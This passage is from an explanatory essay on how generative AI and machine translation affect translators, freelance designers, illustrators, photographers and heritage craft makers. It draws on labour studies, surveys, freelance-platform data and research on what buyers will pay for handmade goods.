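Artists can also respond by withholding their work. On 11 November 2022 the online gallery DeviantArt introduced its own image generator and by default allowed artists' uploads to be used as training data. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin compared digital artists who did not use AI with people who make physical crafts, and found that the digital artists published 21 percent fewer works afterwards. This measures willingness to publish and does not show that they drew or earned less.

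### Translators

Translators have faced learning machines for longer than illustrators have. Google Translate, which learns from existing translations, became a phone app in 2010. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) used differences between places to estimate Google Translate's effect on the profession. In 2013, Frey's estimates had given translators only a moderate risk of automation.

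The underlying paper, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, covers 695 local labour markets in the United States. Where people took up Google Translate more, translator employment did worse. An instrumental-variable analysis gave the same result, and placebo tests, which look for an effect where the app should have had none, supported it. Demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs also fell for all five languages studied, including Spanish and Chinese. In an essay for Convoco, Frey estimates that employers would otherwise have created about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. That is a large number for an occupation that had about 51,000 people in 2008.

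The method probably misses some of the loss. Translators work remotely, so when a firm in Denver starts using the app, the person who loses the work may live in Boston. Places that search for Google Translate more may also differ in other ways, such as having more immigrants, and the instrument corrects for this only if it is valid.

These jobs were never created, so the number of translators could keep rising, though more slowly than it would have without machine translation. Official counts did rise through the 2010s. As late as June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the predicted mass loss of translators' jobs had not happened, even though machine translation between major languages had been very good for years. Two years later, the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' share of US employment is almost 20 percent below its peak, with most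 of the fall in the last five years, and that their typical pay has fallen behind pay in the economy as a whole.

As with the English bootmakers, openings dried up before the number of workers fell. But pay is falling too, as it did for handloom weavers and not for the bootmakers. The newer language models may have caused the steeper recent decline, but the Financial Times comparison has no control group, so it cannot prove this.

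Demand for translation does not seem to have grown enough to make up for lower prices. Frey reports that US translation industry revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, a rise of about 10 percent. Consumer prices rose by about 18 percent over the same period, so clients spent less in real terms. The number of words translated must have risen enormously, but machines translated most of the additional ones.

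*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, reports that translators on freelance platforms saw sharp losses in completed tasks and average earnings after ChatGPT's release. Hui and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yilmaz and coauthors, which found that Google's improved machine translation cut online translators' work most for texts with analytical elements. Analytical texts use standard terms and plain sentences, and a reader can tell if they make sense, though they are usually considered demanding.

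### What clients asked for in 2026

Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, compared Upwork job posts with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Their figures run to the first half of 2026, about three years later than the first platform studies. The last column here is calculated from the other two.

| Category | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in a year (points) | Relative change in share |
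|---|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |
| 3D modelling and computer-aided design | 1.34% | +0.04 | +3% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.16% | −0.68 | −12% |
| Content writing | 1.27% | −0.57 | −31% |

Demand for illustration fell considerably, but demand for graphic design barely fell. A graphic designer often has to combine pictures, type and a client's existing material into a file that a printer or website can use, while an illustrator delivers the picture itself. Art and illustration also made up 5.9 percent of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.1 percent of the job posts.

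Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts on Upwork fell at more than twice the rate of all posts. Because the total was also falling, a category could make up a larger share of posts and still offer less work.

In 43 of 63 categories, work lost share if people used ChatGPT heavily for it or gained share if they didn't. About half would fit this pattern if ChatGPT use and changes in share were unrelated, so the link is real but weak. Fourteen categories lost share even though people used ChatGPT relatively little for them. Some of those losses may come from other AI tools, such as dedicated image generators and coding agents, which the comparison leaves out.

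Clients offer freelancers about 52 percent more for a fixed-price project that involves AI than for a similar project that does not. Hourly contracts for AI-related work involve about 41 percent more hours, but the hourly rate is only about 1.5 percent higher. Clients seem to be buying bigger projects, such as AI-generated video together with editing and motion graphics, and paying about the same for each hour. Both companies have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers go well together, and these comparisons do not show that AI caused the larger budgets.

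*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, describes an "adoption bind" that affects both freelancers who use AI tools and those who don't. Designers who refuse the tools work more slowly than their competitors. Those who use them rely on something their clients could use directly, and they lose their speed advantage once everyone else uses the tools too.

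### Artists with employers

Most artists do not sell individual jobs through online platforms. The economist Christos Makridis used national surveys from 2017 to 2024 to compare US artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to language models. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis gives exposure scores of about 0.70 for composers and music directors, 0.54 for animators and special-effects artists, about 0.50 for art directors, about 0.27 for craft artists and 0.04 for dancers.

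Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to those in less exposed ones. Employment grew more slowly in some of the more exposed occupations in 2023, but the differences were modest and depended on the method. The rise in working hours was clearer. In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, Makridis suggests that artists may be trying out more versions and coordinating more without earning more. If so, their hourly pay has fallen, which a study of annual earnings would miss.

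The hours began to rise in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so something else probably started the rise. The exposure scores are a bigger weakness because they estimate what a language model can help with, while an illustrator's main competitor is an image generator. A comparison of composers with dancers is also weak evidence about illustrators, whom the national surveys group with painters and sculptors. Makridis cautions in *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) that the data capture the early days of the technology.

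Evidence about animators and game artists is thinner still. Game studios laid off staff from 2022 to 2026, and *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) cites work that finds illustrators and other artists who make game assets particularly exposed. Small independent studios hire these artists as freelancers. The paper raises the possibility that AI tools will lead to more games with less paid work in each one. But it has no comparison group, and many of the layoffs followed a hiring boom during the pandemic. Visual artists report lost opportunities in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), but workers seldom know why a client stopped hiring them.

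### The slump that came at the same time

Interest rates started to rise in March 2022, one month before DALL-E 2 and eight months before ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues showed that unemployment risk in AI-exposed jobs was already rising before ChatGPT. When they left interest rates out of their model, exposure to language models appeared to do a lot of harm after ChatGPT's release. That extra harm almost disappeared when they let the effect of interest rates differ between exposed and unexposed jobs.

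That result concerns employees in broad occupational groups and does not directly apply to freelancers. The platform studies compare kinds of work month by month on the same site, which cancels out a general fall in spending but not a fall that hits one kind of work harder. If technology start-ups buy many blog posts and cut their marketing first when interest rates rise, writing would do worse than data entry even without ChatGPT. The post counts by Demirci and colleagues also begin in July 2021, in the middle of the pandemic boom in online work.

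This objection applies much less to the stock-image study, which compares pictures of tennis balls with pictures of branded shops on one site. Higher interest rates would probably not affect only the tennis-ball pictures. The 2022 slump is also a minor concern for the translator study, because its data cover a long period. These two studies therefore provide stronger evidence of displacement than the better-known studies of ChatGPT.

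Freelance platforms are also a small market. Upwork's revenue in 2023 was $689 million. Its jobs are short, remote and separate from one another, which makes them easier to replace than a post in a design department. Hui and colleagues could not observe whether clients who left the platform hired someone elsewhere, though they cite earlier evidence that freelancers rarely work through several platforms and that online hiring is a poor substitute for ordinary hiring. These limits suggest that the early losses on platforms overstate what happened to creative workers in general in 2023. They may understate later losses, however, because AI agents have since become much better at freelance projects.

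### What the results do to the claims about repetition and creativity

In these studies, the jobs vulnerable to automation are repetitive in that they resemble a vast number of existing examples, though no client orders the same blog post or illustration twice. They are also short, and the client can judge the result at a glance and discard it without loss. Stock images fit this description almost perfectly.

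Creativity gave little protection. On Upwork, designers and artists lost about as much as proofreaders did, although Frey and Osborne's classifier had put proofreaders at high risk and fine artists among the safest. Unusual work did better than ordinary work in the stock-image market, but that finding is about how crowded a subject is, and a photographer of rare railway signals may be no more inventive than one who photographs sunsets.

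The size of a job seems to predict demand for it better than creativity does. Video and animation have gained share while illustration has lost it, and this is probably not because editors are more original than illustrators. A video needs a script, footage, cuts, sound and graphics that fit together, and one bad step can spoil it, so a client who can generate a clip still needs someone to assemble the film. Gans and Goldfarb describe this kind of bottleneck. The bottleneck would weaken if a single system could do every step, and clients on Upwork already ask freelancers to make and edit AI-generated video.

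## What craft workers report and what buyers will pay for

Job posts on freelance platforms cover only a small part of the market for illustration and translation. Most of the rest goes through publishers, agencies and regular clients, who keep no public record of the commissions they stopped giving, so the main evidence there is what workers report. In most recent surveys, between a quarter and three fifths of illustrators, translators and photographers report losing work to generative AI, though respondents may not be typical. Makers of traditional handmade goods mostly complain about a shortage of trainees instead. Both groups hope that customers will pay extra for human work, and experiments suggest that many will, at least for gifts and art, if they know who made it.

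### What illustrators, translators and photographers say they have lost

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its 12,500 members and some other authors. According to Books+Publishing's *A third of translators report losing work due to AI*, 787 people replied. European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators had lost work because of generative AI. Only 8 percent of translators and 5 percent of illustrators had used it because a publisher asked them to.

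Publishers Weekly's coverage of a later report by British trade associations includes the same two percentages, along with the shares of respondents whose earnings had fallen. These figures almost certainly come from the 2024 survey, so they don't show that losses have levelled off since then.

Jiang and colleagues ran a newer survey of 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They asked online applicants to provide a portfolio or similar proof that they were professionals. Besides the losses in the table, 90 percent said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, 57 percent said they had less power to negotiate, and a third said clients or employers now expected work sooner.

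| Who replied | Replies | Lost or disrupted work because of AI | Lower income because of AI | Use generative AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK translators, 2024 | part of 787 | 36% | 43% | 37% |
| UK illustrators, 2024 | part of 787 | 26% | 37% | 12% |
| Visual artists, mostly in North America, 2025–26 | 378 | 61% | 54% | 15% |
| Members of the Association of Photographers, 2026 | about 600 | 58% | – | – |
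| UK novelists, 2025 | 258 | – | 39% | – |

The figure for novelists is from the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. Some novelists had lost the other work that pays for their novel writing, which suggests that when AI replaces one kind of writing, it can also reduce another.

About one in five members of the Association of Photographers replied to its survey. If 58 percent of them lost work, the share among all members could be anywhere from 12 percent, if no one else did, to 92 percent, if everyone else did. About 6 percent replied to the Society of Authors survey, so the possible range there is wider. People who have lost work have more reason to reply, which probably inflates the published figures. But people who have already left the profession usually don't receive the survey, which lowers the figures.

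The figures for photographers' financial losses look especially unreliable. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that the average loss rose from £14,400 in the 2025 survey to £34,900 in 2026, while the share who had lost work stayed the same. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) gives a total loss equivalent to $1.4 million, or about £1.01 million. That is only 29 times the average loss, so the average seems to come from about 29 people, although around 350 said they had lost work.

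The photographers also reported that their income rose by 10 percent in a year, while the number of commissioned images they licensed fell by 65 percent. Both can be true if the remaining commissions pay better, or if the photographers who earned least stopped replying.

Illustrators' earnings may have diverged in a similar way. The Daily Cartoonist (2025) reports from Darren Di Lieto's annual *State of Illustration* that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain and falling for part-timers. According to downthetubes' *Hireillo's new State of Illustration 2025 report points to decline*, about 1,500 people answered over several years, and the results suggest the number of illustrators is shrinking. Illustrators commonly start part-time, so the fall in part-time earnings could be an early sign that fewer people are entering the field. It could also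 have nothing to do with AI.

The Australian Society of Authors asked people whether they had lost opportunities because of generative AI. Six percent said yes, up from 4 percent in its previous survey, while 47 percent said no and 47 percent were unsure. These answers are hard to interpret because an illustrator whose client stops writing may not know why, and could honestly give any of the three.

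### Whether people who use the tools do better

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of AI models in five fields of design and video, included a survey of creative professionals. Two thirds said that using AI had raised their earnings, and 80 percent expected it to enhance creativity. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, by contrast, 99 percent disliked generative AI and 85 percent never used it at work.

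The two samples probably differ a lot. Someone who agrees to help evaluate AI models is likely to find them useful. Jiang and colleagues recruited mostly through artists' social networks, did not pay respondents, and told them that the survey was about AI's effects on their workplaces. They acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views. Neither result is a good estimate for designers or artists as a whole.

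Interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* suggest that people who use AI often also see it taking freelancers' work. Of the 30 people interviewed, 21 used generative AI, and 13 of those users said it was replacing freelancers' work, compared with three of the nine non-users. A graphic designer who used the tools estimated that AI took 15 minutes at most to make a logo that once took three to five days. With so few people, the difference between users and non-users could be chance, but the users' answers count against the idea that only people who refuse the tools feel threatened.

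Opinion in the games industry has turned quickly against generative AI. GDC, which runs a large annual conference for people who make games, found that 52 percent of those it surveyed thought the technology was harming the industry, up from 30 percent a year earlier and 18 percent the year before that. Visual and technical artists were the most negative, at 64 percent. TechSpot reports that 30 percent of people at game studios used the tools, compared with 58 percent at publishers, support teams and marketing firms. The industry had been laying people off for several years, and these opinions do not measure how many artists lost work to AI.

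### Endangered crafts

Makers of traditional goods have different worries. The British charity Heritage Crafts publishes a Red List that classifies traditional crafts by how likely they are to survive into the next generation. The list covers practices that depend on manual skill and have lasted at least two generations, so it excludes translation and most illustration.

For the 2025 edition, the charity contacted more than 900 organisations and individuals, according to IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025). It classed each craft by both the number of makers and trainees and a judgement of its prospects. A craft is endangered if it has enough makers to teach the next generation but its future is in serious doubt, and critically endangered if it is at serious risk of disappearing. As a rough guide, Bertram (2017) writes in the first edition, *The Radcliffe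 Red List of Endangered Crafts*, that crafts with fewer than five practitioners were likely to be critically endangered and those with more than a hundred were likely to be viable.

Heritage Crafts' *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions* lists 72 critically endangered crafts, 93 endangered and 115 viable in 2025, out of 285 assessed. The number at risk rose from 146 in 2023 to 165, but the charity also assessed 26 more crafts, so the share at risk rose only from 56 to 58 percent.

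Automation is a small part of what makers complain about. In 2025 the charity blamed rising costs, a lack of structured training, and market pressures. In 2017 Bertram asked an open question about threats and sorted the answers into eight groups containing about 45 points. Only one mentions mechanisation, computer-controlled machines and digital printing, as possible reasons for a general loss of skill. Three more involve competition from cheaper or mass-produced goods. Even if all four count as automation, they make up less than a tenth of the points.

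That is a share of complaints, though, and doesn't measure how much machines contributed to the decline. Factories took the mass market from many of these crafts generations ago, and the remaining makers sell to people who specifically want handmade goods. A broom maker today would be more likely to mention the price of a workshop than the invention of the broom machine, but machines are a much larger part of the reason Britain has so few broom makers.

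Some crafts are declining even though machines have not taken over the work. FE Week reports that the Building Crafts College would not commit to running a three-year organ-building apprenticeship because it was not confident of filling later years, despite government funding of up to £27,000 and what its manager called "pent-up demand". Organ builders are retiring, and their trade body fears that firms will close without a successor. Gold beating has died out in Britain, mainly because of cheaper supplies from China, according to the BBC's *Heritage Crafts*.

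Matte painting for films, a new entry in 2025, is a clearer case of technological change. Artists used to paint background scenery on glass, and VFX Voice's *New Tools Keep Expanding the Canvas for Today's Matte Painters* (2025) describes the shift of most of this work to digital. People did the digital painting, so the old skill disappeared before learning machines were involved.

The Red List is a poor way to detect displacement in larger trades. In 2017 Bertram classed cabinetmaking, tailoring, stone carving and stonemasonry as viable. A trade that shrank from 2,000 people to 200 could still be classed as viable, because 200 people are enough to pass on the skill.

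### What the word "handmade" is worth

In 2015 the marketing researchers Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer published four studies of what they called the handmade effect. They varied whether people believed a product was handmade or machine-made, and people found the handmade version more attractive. The researchers proposed that buyers feel a handmade object symbolically contains love. They also tested whether effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity or the maker's pride could explain the result instead, and love still mattered. *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), an American Marketing Association release, adds that the effect appeared even when buyers did not know who had made the product.

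The effect depended on why people were buying. They preferred handmade gifts for those they loved but not for more distant acquaintances, and they paid more when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the product that worked best. *Made with Love*, from the Queensland University of Technology, reports that messages about loving craftsmanship appeal to shoppers who choose gifts carefully, while hurried shoppers respond better to simple information.

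Much of this evidence comes from asking people how attractive they find a product or whether they intend to buy it, and they can answer without spending anything. Bids are better evidence. An article in The Irish Times describes an experiment in which people bid for physical art prints that had been randomly assigned descriptions of how much AI had contributed. Even "trace amounts of AI involvement" substantially lowered the value compared with prints described as entirely a human artist's work.

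A craft worker needs a premium large enough to cover the extra hours of working by hand. Springut estimates that a carved capital costs three times as much to make by hand as with a robot, so a 20 percent premium would fall far short. A modest premium might be enough for a small gift that takes half an hour longer to make by hand. The makers who answered Bertram reported that high prices put customers off and that many customers did not understand how much time the work takes.

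Goldberg and Lam studied real purchases on a stock-image marketplace, where sales of images made without AI fell sharply even though AI images were labeled. The premium for human work therefore seems to be strongest for gifts, which can express love, and for art that people buy for themselves. It seems weak where the picture is only a component of something else, such as an advertisement.

### Whether richer buyers will keep crafts going

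The economist Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, argues in the essay *What will be scarce?* that demand for human labour could survive even if machines made most things more cheaply. He expects that as people get richer, they will spend more on goods they value partly because of who made them. According to The Irish Times, which describes the essay, wealthy people already do this when they hire personal trainers instead of joining large classes and buy paintings instead of posters.

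Suppose that spending on handmade goods rises with income to the power 1.5, so that it grows faster than income. If everyone's income doubles, this spending grows by a factor of

2^1.5 ≈ 2.83

and its share of people's budgets rises by a factor of 1.41. A sector that took 1 percent of spending would then take 1.4 percent. Makers' pay would also have to double to keep up with everyone else's, so the extra money would buy only about 1.41 times as many hours of work. That would be a good result for existing makers, but it would create few places for people who lose other jobs.

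The Irish Times raises the objection that the gains from automation may go to a small group, leaving many people to compete for business from a few customers. Under the same formula, suppose ten people each have an income of 1 and spend 1 unit on handmade goods. If their total income doubles and they share it equally, they spend 28 units in total. If one person gets the whole increase, that person has an income of 11 and spends 36 of the group's total of about 45 units. Total spending is higher, although in reality one person can use only a limited number of handmade goods. But the makers now depend on one customer for four fifths of their income, and the other nine people may want to become makers too.

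Some crafts have recently gained customers. In 2025 Heritage Crafts introduced a "resurgent" category, which includes hazel basket making and side saddle making. The charity attributes these recoveries partly to a new appreciation of handmade things during the pandemic and partly to its own grants. Because these crafts are small, a few hundred loyal buyers can make a large difference.

### Proving that a person made it

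A premium for human work is of little use if buyers cannot recognise such work. The Irish Times cites a study in which people judged the sender of a message much more harshly when told that AI had written it, but did not suspect AI when nobody told them. Sellers of AI work therefore have a good reason not to disclose how it was made.

An invented example shows how this can drive out human artists. Suppose buyers value a print at £200 if a person drew it and £80 if AI made it, and an artist needs £150 to make one worthwhile. If buyers can't tell the two apart and a share *h* of the prints are human work, they will pay about

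80 + 120*h*

pounds for any print. The artist can carry on only if *h* is at least 58 percent. Once AI sellers push the share below that, artists leave, the share falls further, and the price sinks towards £80, even though buyers would gladly have paid £200 for the real thing. A trustworthy label would solve the problem if it cost less than £50 per print.

Labels such as "handmade" are hard to define, because most products involve both people and machines. Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer point out that this leaves managers a lot of freedom in describing them. A statue that a robot spent ten days cutting and carvers spent two weeks finishing is, in a sense, both handmade and machine-made. Bertram's respondents complained that customers do not distinguish "made" from "finished". *Heritage Crafts at Risk*, from the Museum of English Rural Life, describes cricket balls marked "Made in England"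 that came from India and Pakistan and were only finished by English firms.

The name Harris Tweed has firmer protection. Since 1993, British law has reserved it for cloth that islanders weave by hand at home in the Outer Hebrides, from wool spun and dyed there. Bertram classed Harris Tweed weaving as viable in 2017, which suggests the label helps, though hand weaving in general was also viable without one. The islands' inspectors can check a loom in a weaver's house, but it is much harder to check how someone wrote a book. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark that relies mainly on authors' own declarations. The guild can act against any misuse of its trademark that it discovers.

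Artists told Jiang and colleagues that many publishers forbid AI, most conventions ban it from artists' stalls, and art directors blacklist illustrators caught using it. Advertising clients were less strict. One illustrator said the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers who cared about handmade work.

However, honest artists have to spend time proving that they didn't use AI. Some illustrators now make videos of their process for customers, according to The Irish Times. One artist in Jiang and colleagues' survey had seen others falsely accused of using AI, and now records the making of most pieces as a precaution.
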